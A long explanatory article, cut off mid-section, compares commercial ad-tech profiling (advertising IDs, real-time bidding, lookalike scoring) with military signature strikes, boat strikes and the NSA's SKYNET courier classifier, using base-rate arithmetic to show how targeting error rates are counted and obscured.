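# Commercial Behavioral Profiling in Military Targeting

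## Consumer profiling, signature strikes and how errors are counted

Commercial behavioral profiling means recording what people do, mainly on their phones and computers, and using those records to predict what they will do next. Advertisers use it to decide who sees an advertisement. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have adopted similar techniques, and in some cases the same records, to decide whom to watch and whom to attack. Documented cases range from American drone strikes in Pakistan to the Iran war of 2026, and they vary widely in how much they draw on advertising.

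Consumer profiling and signature strikes both infer who someone is from their resemblance to a known group. Analysts start with a small group they are sure about, such as customers who bought a certain car or couriers who carried messages for an armed group. They then search a very large population, known only by its behavior, for people who behave like that group. The search can select someone who does not belong to the group or miss someone who does.

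### How a phone's location reaches a broker

To profile someone, an advertiser must be able to recognize the same person more than once. On the web, advertisers mostly did this with cookies, small text files that a server stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. Cookies rarely work in phone apps, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) pointed out in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*. Phones instead have an advertising ID, a number that Apple or Google assigns to the device so that advertisers can follow it across apps, and that the owner can reset.

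A phone's advertising ID doesn't contain its owner's name, and companies often describe records filed under such IDs as anonymous. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls them pseudonymous. If the records show where the phone is at night and during work hours, they usually identify its owner, because very few people share the same home and work addresses.

One of the two main ways location data leaves a phone is through a software development kit (SDK), which is code that an outside company writes and an app developer builds into the app. An SDK may count the app's users or fetch its advertisements. If the owner has let the app read the phone's location, the SDK can usually read it too and send it to the company that wrote the SDK. By 2014, according to Zuiderveen Borgesius, one analytics firm, Flurry, had its software on more than 1.4 billion mobile devices.

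The other route is real-time bidding, the automatic auction of advertising slots. When someone opens a weather app with an empty slot, an online marketplace called an ad exchange sends competing companies a bid request, a message describing the slot and the phone, sometimes with the phone's location and some guesses about its owner. The companies' computers estimate what the view is worth and submit bids, and the winner's ad appears, all within milliseconds. Staff at the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained the consequences in a December 2024 post. Some popular exchanges handle tens of billions of auctions a day, and each auction may broadcast a person's data to dozens of bidders, only one of whom shows an ad. The losing bidders receive the same message as the winner, and few if any technical controls prevent them from keeping it. App owners also have a reason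 to include more data, since buyers pay more for a slot when they know more about the person viewing it.

Mobilewalla, a company in Georgia, is a data broker, which collects, packages and sells records about people it has no direct dealings with. The FTC (2024) alleged that between January 2018 and June 2020 it collected more than 500 million advertising IDs paired with precise locations, and that it kept data from advertising auctions even when it had lost them. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Mobilewalla took the phone's latitude and longitude, a time stamp and the advertising ID from bid requests. The exchanges' terms prohibited this. Mobilewalla also bought location data from other brokers, according to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), so one record may pass through several companies before anyone uses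 it. The case led to a consent order, so no court tested the allegations.

A buyer at the end of this chain receives a very long table in which each row holds an ID, a place and a time. Two ways of searching it recur in the military cases. The buyer can draw a boundary on a map, called a geofence, and list every phone that was inside it during a given hour, or pick one phone and follow it backward and forward in time.

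### From known customers to a scored list

The table records where phones went. To decide which of the phones' owners to advertise to, marketers use lookalike scoring, which ranks a population by its resemblance to a small group of known cases, called the seed. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*, a 2016 monograph, describes the aim as finding "unknown users" in the ad exchanges whose interests resemble those of customers who have already bought.

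Facebook advertisers see almost nothing of how the new audience is chosen. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) explains that the advertiser supplies a list of people, Facebook matches them to accounts, and the advertiser then selects a country and a size for the new audience, between 1% and 10% of that country's population. Facebook's owner, Meta, accepts a starting list of 100 people but recommends 1,000 to 5,000, according to Shopify's merchant guide *Lookalike Audiences*. The size setting fixes the length of the final list before anyone has looked at the evidence. In a country of 50 million, the smallest setting returns 500,000 people, whether the product has a million likely buyers there or a thousand.

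Behind the screen, engineers mostly work in one of two ways. Some measure similarity directly. They turn each user's behavior into a list of numbers, so that users who act alike get similar lists, and then compare a new user's list with those of the seed. The Chinese app WeChat has used a system of this kind to recommend articles, and *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) gives its formula. In words:

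score = 0.3 × (similarity to the seed group as a whole) + 0.7 × (similarity to the part of the seed group closest to this user)

Both similarities are cosines, which reach 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Because of the weights, a user who strongly resembles one cluster of the seed can score well while looking little like the average seed member. *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023) describes Walmart's system, which searches the whole customer base for similar people and then ranks them, either by the same similarity or with a separate model.

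The alternative is to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell two groups apart. Engineers give it seed users and non-seed users, and it estimates the probability that each other person belongs with the seed. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) points out that the people with the highest scores are not guaranteed to be the ones most like the seed. The classifier learns what separates the groups, so if seed customers fly somewhat more than other people, somebody who flies every day may outrank all the real customers while resembling none of them.

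The Yahoo system in *Audience Prospecting for Dynamic-Product-Ads in Native Advertising* (2023) compares people who engaged with a product against a random sample of users. It treats the people in that sample as uninterested, though nobody has established that they are, and some will be future buyers. The system selects people who score above a threshold, which the advertiser may lower to reach more people.

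Profiling does not require anyone to know why a pattern holds. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts the case of a website that listed scholarships, where visitors in general clicked on an advertisement for the Art Institute 2.7% of the time. The rate was 13.5% for visitors who were still in high school, expected to finish college within three years, had indicated a certain military interest and had not yet seen the advertisement. The reason for the link with the military was unknown.

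### How armed forces find and choose a target

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an emerging target into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find a target is to detect something that meets the commander's criteria, and to fix it is to confirm its identity and locate it precisely enough to attack. Sensors then track it continuously, and if they lose it, staff may have to fix it again. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the law of war and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. After the engagement, they assess whether it had the effect they wanted.

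Profiling is used in the first two steps, when someone decides that a person is worth looking at and then that the person is who they appear to be. The later checks depend on those decisions. For example, an estimate of civilian harm will be wrong if it counts a civilian as the target. There may also be little time for these steps. Under the doctrine, an attack can be completed within minutes, and an armed drone that detects a target itself may find and fix it almost at once.

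Much of the work of finding targets is pattern-of-life analysis, the description of a person's or place's routine from repeated observation. The doctrine lists enemy leaders' habits and movement patterns among the information that targeting requires. *Activity-Based Intelligence*, a 2015 article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes the analysts' problem as telling abnormal or significant activity from normal patterns. Civilian researchers do similar work for shops and services. *Pattern Recognition for Spatio-temporal Dynamics*, a project at the University of Southern California's InfoLab, extracts people's life patterns from GPS records and lists personalized recommendations as an important use.

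Analysts can use a known target's pattern of life, or routine, to predict where that person will be. They may also use an unidentified person's routine to decide what sort of person they are watching. This is roughly the difference between a personality strike, which targets a named individual, and a signature strike, which targets unidentified people because their behavior matches a set of signs. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects signs that US officials have described to reporters, including armed men driving toward the Afghan border.

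*Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, sorts drone targets into three groups: known leaders, operatives closely identified with a group, and people suspected because of their behavior. For each, they ask whether the target is of high value, whether anyone has confirmed the target's identity, and whether there is reason to believe the target is a hostile combatant. Strikes on people suspected because of their behavior are the hardest to justify, since in some cases nobody can be certain that they are combatants. Davis and colleagues consider it an open legal question when, if ever, a probabilistic judgment that someone belongs to a terrorist group is enough to justify an attack. Answering it requires knowing how large the probability is, which is hard to judge by intuition.

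### Counting the errors

Suppose an agency searches a town of 10,000 people for 10 members of an armed group. It has a test based on phone behavior that flags 90% of members and 1% of everyone else. (The numbers are invented.) The results would look like this:

| | Members | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

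The *base rate* is the share of the searched population that belongs to the group, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. *Recall* is the share of the group that the test flags, here 9 out of 10, so the miss rate is 10%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of outsiders whom the test wrongly flags, here 1% of 9,990, or about 100 people. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who belong to the group, here 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

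If 10 people in a population of 10,000 belong to the group being sought, a test with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 9 members and 100 outsiders. It is therefore wrong about eleven of every twelve people it flags. The test is still about 99% accurate, because it classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 people correctly. A test that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate, so a high accuracy figure doesn't show that most of the people flagged are members.

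Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after the flag = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a person belongs to the group, before any test result, are 10 to 9,990. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the test flags a member as an outsider. It equals recall divided by the false-positive rate, or 90% / 1% = 90. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

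In the formula, the likelihood ratio describes the test, and the prior odds describe the population that someone has chosen to search. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were members, the same test would flag 900 of them and 90 outsiders, for a precision of 91%. A test's precision in a militants' camp is therefore a poor guide to its precision in a city.

Further evidence can make up for a low prior probability. A second sign as strong as the first would multiply the odds by 90 again, to about 8 to 1, or 89%. But this holds only if the second sign is independent of the first, meaning that outsiders who show one are no more likely than other outsiders to show the other. Suppose the test flagged a shopkeeper because he often calls members of the group, and analysts then notice that members often visit his shop. Both facts may result from his trade, and counting them as two pieces of evidence would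 then overstate the case against him, perhaps greatly.

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a person. If the agency raises the threshold until the test flags only half the members and 0.1% of outsiders, it flags 5 people correctly and 10 wrongly, and precision rises to a third. If it lowers the threshold until the test catches all 10 members at a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 outsiders, and precision drops to 2%. The choice between these settings depends on how bad it is to miss a member compared with how bad it is to flag an outsider, which is a judgment made by whoever sets the threshold, not a mathematical result.

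Advertisers usually judge such a list by its *lift*, which is how many times better it is than choosing at random. In the town the lift is about 83, since 8.3% of flagged people belong to the group, compared with 0.1% of the population. The scholarship website's rule had a lift of 5. Zuiderveen Borgesius also gives a hypothetical rule for chair advertisements that raises the click rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, a lift of 4, and quotes a data-mining textbook in which the response rate to an offer rises from 2.5% to 5%, a lift of 2. The textbook says that "at the level of individual consumers, data mining predictions are nearly always wrong." Advertisers still pay for them because the same 200 offers bring in ten customers instead of five, and each of the 190 wasted offers costs little.

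Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which people in the table really belong to the group. Researchers can run trials on data where the answers are known. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* used a collection of labeled digits, made one digit the seed, and checked whether the program could find the rest. Advertisers learn the answers from clicks and purchases. An agency looking for a secret group has neither labeled data nor this kind of feedback. It can estimate recall from members it already knows, but these may be the careless ones and differ from those still in hiding. It can estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on ordinary people and assuming that none of them belongs to the group, which causes little error when members are rare. Precision is harder to estimate because the agency must find out who the flagged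 people were, one at a time.

### Data, method and yardstick

An armed force can adopt any of advertising's data, scoring method, and way of judging success, with or without the others.

Commercial data can be enough to find a safe house without scoring anyone. Mike Yeagley, a contractor who acquired such data for US intelligence agencies, described one case in *How US Intelligence Agencies Buy And Use Programmatic Data For Surveillance*, an article in the trade publication AdExchanger. Suspected terrorists had learned to stop using mobile phones, but their wives, children and drivers had not. Analysts tracked those phones by advertising ID and by location data from SDKs. When phones known from an old safe house all turned up at a new address, the analysts concluded that they had found the new safe house. This method takes only a table and a map, and its likely errors are also simple. For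 example, a driver may have changed employers, or a family may be visiting relatives.

An agency can use the methods of consumer profiling without any commercial data, for instance by training a classifier on phone records that it intercepted itself. Yeagley saw little difference in kind between consumer profiling and military targeting, and said that looking for "soccer moms" or for people who like gadgets was "the same concept." His remark is good evidence that people in the business notice the similarity, but weaker evidence that one side copied the other. Lenders also score strangers by their similarity to past cases, and Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions one firm that found buyers of chrome-skull car accessories more likely to default. The designers of a military system that ranks people by resemblance may have learned the technique from marketing, banking or a statistics course.

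Of the data, scoring methods and measures of success that a military can borrow from advertising, the measures are the easiest to overlook because a force can adopt them without buying anything. An official can report that a list is eighty times better than chance or that eleven out of twelve people on it do not belong, and both may be true of the same list. Advertisers prefer the first figure for sound commercial reasons. Whether those reasons still apply when the decision is to kill is a separate question from whether the data and scoring are good. Drone video analysts who have never handled an advertising ID can still judge their work as advertisers do if they count the militants they hit and do not look closely at the other people they hit.

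## Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

The CIA's first drone strike in Pakistan, in June 2004, killed Nek Muhammad, a militant leader the agency had been hunting by name. For the next few years, the agency struck rarely and mostly targeted named men. In 2008, the last year of George W. Bush's presidency, the White House relaxed the rules. The New York Times reported in February that drone crews no longer had to confirm a leader's identity and could attack convoys with the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run. Strikes in Pakistan rose from a handful in 2007 to 36 in 2008 and 122 in 2010, according to the research group New America.

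CIA analysts chose targets for these strikes using drone video, intercepted communications and informants. No public evidence suggests that the agency bought advertising data for the strikes or ranked people with an advertiser's software. Like marketers, though, its analysts drew conclusions about people from their resemblance to others. A marketer can inspect the score and threshold behind such a conclusion, but the CIA has never published the list of signs it looked for, so outsiders know only what officials have told reporters.

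*Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) is a New York Times article based on interviews with three dozen current and former advisers to President Barack Obama. It reports that signature strikes under Obama hit training camps and suspicious compounds in areas that militants controlled. Some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too loose. They joked that when the agency saw "three guys doing jumping jacks," it took them for a terrorist training camp. Skeptics pointed out that men loading fertilizer into a truck might be bomb makers or farmers.

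Farmers far outnumber bomb makers, so nearly everyone flagged for handling fertilizer is a farmer. Likewise, many men in Pakistan's tribal areas routinely carried rifles, so a group of armed men was weak evidence of militancy unless analysts knew something else about them.

Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen. Al-Qaeda's branch there then seized territory during the unrest of 2011, and by the spring of 2012 he had let the military attack people whose names it did not know. Officials told Becker and Shane that the Yemeni criteria were tighter than the Pakistani ones because they required evidence of a threat to the United States. Officials also renamed the attacks "terrorist attack disruption strikes" and kept the criteria secret.

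In August 2012 a drone in eastern Yemen killed an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda days before, along with a village policeman and three strangers who had come to talk to the imam. Cori Crider, a lawyer, later went to Washington with a relative of the two villagers, but no official would tell them why. In The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms*, Crider concludes that software almost certainly recommended the strike, because the United States admits to attacking unidentified people and relies heavily on intercepted signals in Yemen. This conclusion is a guess, since analysts watching five men meet could have made the same mistake without software.

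### Who was a combatant

Several officials told Becker and Shane that the Obama administration counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved after his death that he was innocent. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reported that this way of counting was thought to date from the Bush years. Military doctrine does not define "military-age male", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require a biometric scan of any male between 15 and 70.

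This way of counting has a large effect on any measure of accuracy. In the invented town described earlier, the test flagged 9 members of the armed group and 100 outsiders, for a precision of 8%. Suppose all 109 were men, an attack killed them, and the agency recorded each as a member unless someone proved otherwise. The recorded precision would be close to 100%, though the test had not improved. It would depend mainly on how thoroughly anyone had investigated who the dead were.

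In June 2011, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said that a year of strikes had not killed a single noncombatant, and a senior official put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits." Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they did not believe the number could be so low. Another official complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

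Counterterrorism officials defended the approach as simple logic. They argued that Al-Qaeda is secretive and suspicious of strangers, so anyone riding to the border in a truck full of guns and bombs is not an innocent neighbor. That is reasonable for the truck, since few outsiders would be in it. But as the officials described it, the approach covered every man in the zone, including one who lived next door.

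In May 2013 the White House denied that it treated all military-age men near a target as combatants. The Director of National Intelligence repeated the denial in July 2016 and published totals for 473 strikes outside the main war zones between 2009 and 2015. By that official count, the strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 noncombatants, which implies that 95% to 98% of the dead were combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, using press reports and field research, estimated that the same strikes killed between 380 and 801 civilians. The official percentage depends on how the government classified each person killed, which outsiders could not check.

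### The meeting at Datta Khel

On March 17, 2011, about 40 men sat in two large circles at an open bus depot in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan, for a jirga, an assembly of elders that settles disputes, over a chromite mine. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, reconstructed the meeting from interviews. Most of the men were tribal leaders appointed by the Pakistani government or members of the tribal police. Four reportedly came from a local Taliban group, because no settlement would hold without its consent. The organizers had told the nearest military post about the meeting ten days in advance. American missiles struck the meeting and killed at least 42 people.

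A drone's video feed would have shown several dozen men, some probably armed, gathered in a district where the Taliban was powerful. If analysts had followed one of the four Taliban members there, they would also have known that militants were present. A meeting of militants would have looked like this, but so would any jirga in that district that dealt with a serious dispute. The likelihood ratio, which compares how often members and outsiders show a sign, was therefore close to 1, and the signs should hardly have changed anyone's opinion about the other men in the circles.

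American officials, speaking anonymously, defended the strike, saying that the group was heavily armed, that some of its members had links to al-Qaeda, and that all of them had behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda. Their behavior does not confirm that they were militants, because it was the reason for attacking them. Cameron Munter, the US ambassador to Pakistan at the time, later remarked that one man's combatant is another man's "chump who went to a meeting." The Datta Khel strike fell within the year in which Brennan claimed there had not been a single noncombatant death.

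In 2012 the Associated Press published villagers' accounts of the ten deadliest strikes in North Waziristan over the preceding year and a half. The villagers reported 194 dead, of whom 138 were militants and 56 were civilians or tribal police. Thirty-eight of the 56 died in the strike at Datta Khel. Militants made up 71% of all the dead, and nearly 90% if Datta Khel is excluded. The second figure is much higher than critics of the program tended to assume, although villagers may have had reasons to misreport who died, and the ten attacks may not all have been signature strikes. When analysts misjudge a gathering, they are wrong about everyone in it, so a method that is usually right can still kill dozens of people by mistake in a single strike.

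### Operation Haymaker and killing on metadata

Better figures exist for Operation Haymaker, a campaign against named men in which US special operations forces hunted members of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and other armed groups in northeastern Afghanistan. They come from secret military slides that The Intercept, an American news site, published in 2015 as *The Drone Papers*. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the operation's airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. Over one five-month period, nearly 90% of the people killed were not the intended targets.

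Fewer than 18% of the dead were the people sought, but how many of the rest were fighters is unknown, so these figures do not show that nine out of ten victims were civilians. If a missile kills a commander and five armed bodyguards, only one death in six is intended, yet every victim may have been a fighter. The totals combine strikes like that with ones that hit a farmer by mistake. Separating them would require determining whether each person killed was a fighter, which the military mostly did not do. It labeled the dead "enemy killed in action" even when they were not the target, and according to the anonymous source of the slides, the label stayed unless evidence later cleared the person.

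Phones were central to this kind of hunting. In April 2014, Michael Hayden debated the law professor David Cole at Johns Hopkins University about the bulk collection of Americans' phone records by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US. Hayden had directed the NSA and then the CIA, including in 2008, when the rules for Pakistan changed. The phone records were metadata, which shows who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Cole quoted a former NSA lawyer's view that metadata reveals everything about a person's life. Hayden agreed and added a remark that has been widely quoted since, "We kill people based on metadata." He then said that the government did not do this with the Americans' records.

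He was defending one program by contrasting it with another, and he did not explain how much other evidence a strike required. He also did not distinguish between using metadata to locate a known man's phone and using it to decide that an unknown caller is a militant, as the NSA tried to do with its model for finding couriers. *The Drone Papers* mostly document the use of metadata to locate people. In the slides, codes for handsets and SIM cards stand for particular individuals. More than half the intelligence used to track potential targets in Yemen and Somalia came from intercepted signals, which a 2013 Pentagon study called "poor" and "limited" there. The source told The Intercept that analysts often assigned a phone to the wrong person and sometimes learned months or years later that they had been following the target's mother.

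### How a targeting unit confirmed its own picture

Errors like these persist if nobody in the unit has a reason to find them. *Target Practice* (Lindsay 2017) describes this happening at the headquarters of a special operations task force in Anbar, a province in western Iraq, where the political scientist Jon Lindsay served as a naval reservist in 2007 and 2008. During his six months there, the unit carried out more than 200 raids and took more than 300 prisoners. It used drones only for surveillance, so his evidence concerns the choice of targets, not drone strikes.

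The unit was built around Navy SEALs, who had trained for raids, and their preference for raids shaped the data from the start. The SEALs who ran informants asked them about suspects and seldom about local politics. Some of the resulting reports would have fitted almost any Iraqi man. Analysts then drew network diagrams in which a line labeled "associated" could turn a delivery boy into a suspect. The PowerPoint slides later prepared on each target omitted the doubts and guesses that had gone into the case. Headquarters kept a top-ten list but divided the places evenly among three subordinate units to avoid seeming to favor any of them.

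The unit received very little feedback that could correct its view of its targets. The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no field for the target's name. The unit did worry about "dry holes," raids that failed to find the person sought, because they wasted scarce aircraft and looked bad in the statistics. But counting dry holes could not reveal raids that found the right man and were wrong about what he had done. When a prisoner knew nothing useful, SEALs tended to blame the interrogator, reasoning that they would not have risked their lives for an innocent man. The top names on the list were the same at the end of the deployment as at the beginning.

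Lindsay is one observer, and he acknowledges a bias, since his job was to promote the unit's work with local tribes, which the raids crowded out. He also thinks drone strikes may be easier to supervise than raids, because they leave digital records that lawyers and senior officials can review. He notes that *The Drone Papers* can be read as the work of a bureaucracy that takes error checking seriously, since someone in Haymaker recorded which of the dead were the intended targets. But having records did not make review easy in Anbar. The file server there held more than a million files, in so many formats and with so many duplicates that finding out whether the raids had hit the right people would have been a research project in itself.

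### Which signs can justify an attack

The law of armed conflict allows attackers to strike people whose names they don't know, as soldiers have always done when firing on strangers in enemy uniform. The target must be a combatant, or a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting at the time, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that the person is a civilian. The argument over signature strikes is therefore about whether a given sign, if analysts have read it correctly, is enough to show that someone is a combatant or is taking a direct part in the fighting.

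In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller assessed whether the reported signs made people lawful targets. He accepted signs such as planning attacks, moving weapons for an armed group or handling explosives, because people who do these things are taking part in the fighting. He thought someone inside an al-Qaeda compound or training camp may be targetable too. He rejected others, including being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity and associating with known militants. Better surveillance would not help in these cases, because the signs would not make a person targetable even if analysts were certain of them. For other signs, such as armed men traveling toward a conflict, he thought the legality of a strike depended on facts that the attacker was unlikely to have beforehand. Heller also argued that human rights law applies where there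 is no armed conflict, and that it would make most signature strikes there unlawful.

The official US position was that the country was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda wherever its members were. In a speech on April 30, 2012, Brennan said that members of al-Qaeda and its associated forces were legitimate targets, just as German and Japanese commanders had been in the Second World War. A critic writing for Common Dreams (2012) called this a gross misreading of the law. Even if Brennan was right, his comparison supports signature strikes less well than personality strikes. The commanders wore uniforms and held known posts, whereas the attacker in a signature strike has to infer that the target is a member.

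Officials also defended signature strikes by their results. One told the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that they had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. That comparison leaves out how many other people died. Reuters had reported in 2010 that of about 500 militants whom officials believed the CIA had killed in Pakistan since the summer of 2008, 14 were top-tier targets and about 25 were mid- to high-level organizers. Officials counted the other 92% as lower-level fighters, though a signature strike does not establish that the people it kills are fighters.

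### The boat strikes since September 2025

The United States has since applied similar reasoning at sea. On September 2, 2025, it began destroying boats it accused of smuggling drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Its strike on November 30, 2026, was the 73rd it had disclosed, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Another strike on December 5 killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

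The military's announcements usually mention that a boat was on a known smuggling route. The November statement also described it as a fast boat and cited "confirmed intelligence" without saying what it was. The military called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities.

In October 2025, Pentagon officials told members of Congress that they did not have to positively identify the people on a boat to strike it, according to Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee who attended the briefing (The Intercept, *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, 2025). She said they needed only a connection to a group the administration had designated as a terrorist organization, or to an affiliate. According to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*, that connection could be "as much as three hops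 away." A hop is one link in a chain of contacts. If everyone had 50 contacts (an invented figure), three hops from a single gang member could include up to 125,000 people.

In December 2025, Pentagon press secretary Kingsley Wilson said of the people killed in boat strikes, "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are." But The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) cited seven government officials who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Both accounts can be true only if Wilson was referring to the kind of people they were, not their individual identities.

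Even that is uncertain for the first boat, which carried 11 people, while almost every later boat carried one to four. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reports that a senior officer on the Joint Staff told Congress that some of the 11 may have been victims of human trafficking. The Pentagon's unreleased report on civilian casualties for 2025 nonetheless found that the boat strikes had killed no civilians, according to two officials who spoke to Turse (2026) for *Total Whitewash*.

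Ordinary policing offers a rough check on the signs. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican critic of the campaign, has said that about a quarter of the suspected boats that the US Coast Guard boards and searches turn out to carry no drugs. Sinking a boat destroys most of the evidence, and the few survivors have not supplied any. Jacobs said officials told her that they did not have enough evidence to hold or try the survivors of one attack.

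Finding drugs would not settle the legal question, because smuggling is a crime and criminals are normally civilians. The administration maintains that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels, but many specialists in the laws of war say that no such conflict exists and that the strikes are unlawful killings. Just Security, a law and policy site, proposed questions for Congress, including what makes someone a member of a listed group and whether a person paid to carry a cartel's drugs is a target. On November 9, 2026, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, partly over the boat strikes. The next day Hegseth called the strikes lawful and the job "well done" (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*).

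## SKYNET: scoring 55 million phones in Pakistan

The CIA has never published the signs it looked for in Pakistan, but figures from an NSA scoring program there have leaked. In 2012 the NSA tested software that ranked about 55 million phones by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. It named the program SKYNET, after the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two briefings about it, and The Intercept (2015) published them. The more detailed one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), gives the method, the size of the seed group and the error rates that the analysts measured.

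Al-Qaeda's leaders used couriers because phones could give them away. The CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers, partly through cell phone calling patterns. The NSA wanted to know whether it could use a handful of known couriers to find others.

### Searching for phones that "behave similarly"

The NSA used bulk call records, and no advertising data appears in either briefing. The records came from Pakistan's major phone companies, according to a separate briefing on travel patterns in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). They show which numbers a phone contacted and when, and which cell towers it connected to, so they can be used to track the owner's movements even if the phone has no apps.

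The analysts turned each phone's records into 80 numbers, called features, that describe the owner's routine, contacts and travel. One was the count of different cell towers the phone had used, which was higher for the couriers because they traveled more than most people. The search covered every phone that had appeared in Pakistan but nowhere outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The analysts chose not to follow chains of calls outward from known suspects, so a phone could score highly even if its owner had never spoken to anyone under suspicion.

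SKYNET's method is lookalike scoring, with a seed of seven pairs of phone number and SIM card. The analysts did not state whether these belonged to seven different men. Meta, Facebook's owner, requires at least 100 people in an advertiser's seed list. Nothing in the briefings suggests that the analysts took the technique from advertisers, and they could have found it in a machine learning textbook.

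The analysts first tried the simplest method, which was to average the features of the known couriers and score every other phone by its distance from that average, or centroid. In early experiments this looked passable, with an equal error rate (the rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common) of 10% to 20%. It did much worse once the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. One weakness of the method is that the average may not resemble any actual courier, as when one travels every week and another every two months.

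They then tried a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as (to invent an example) whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a week and, if so, whether it made fewer than three calls a day. The program picks the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else in the training data. A single tree easily picks up coincidences in that data, so the program grows many trees, each from a random sample of the phones, and considers only a random subset of features for each question. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Unlike the average, a forest can ignore features on which couriers resemble everyone else, and it can give high scores to two different kinds of courier.

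To test the forest, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers and 100,000 phones drawn at random from Pakistan, then checked how highly it scored the seventh courier. They repeated this with each courier left out in turn. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier, much as Yahoo's advertising system assumes that a random sample of users is uninterested in the product.

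Six examples are very few to learn from, so the analysts searched Anchory, an NSA database of intelligence reports, for reports from one office that contained the word "courier." From the phone numbers in those reports, they kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. This gave the program more examples of couriers, but the analysts had chosen them partly because they traveled the way analysts expected couriers to travel.

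### What the analysts measured

The NSA reported the program's error rates at the threshold where it missed half the couriers. The agency also counted how many of the highest-scoring phones in the full search of 55 million were already under surveillance, which it called "tasked".

| Method | Training couriers | False-positive rate at 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Already under surveillance, top 500 | Already under surveillance, top 100 |
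|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Distance from average, all features | Known couriers | 20% | 1/18,000 | not given | not given |
| Distance from average, outgoing features | Known couriers | 43% | 1/27,000 | not given | not given |
| Random forest, outgoing features | Known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, outgoing features | Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

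The random forest did much better than the averaging method, which barely beat random choice when it used only outgoing-activity features. Adding the phones from intelligence reports then cut the false-positive rate by more than 95%.

The mean reciprocal rank fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the extra phones. To calculate it, an analyst ranks each hidden courier among the test phones, divides 1 by each rank, and averages the results. A courier in first place contributes 1 and a courier in tenth place contributes 0.1, so the average depends mostly on the couriers nearest the top. The drop means that the couriers who had ranked best now ranked somewhat lower, even though the middle of the group had moved up. On their closing slide, the analysts listed the false-positive rate of 0.008% together with a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, although no single version of the program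 had achieved both.

### From a rate to a number of people

At a false-positive rate of 0.18%, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 of the 55 million phones. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag 4,400. How many of the flagged phones belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. The table uses three guesses for that number and assumes in each case that the program finds half of the couriers.

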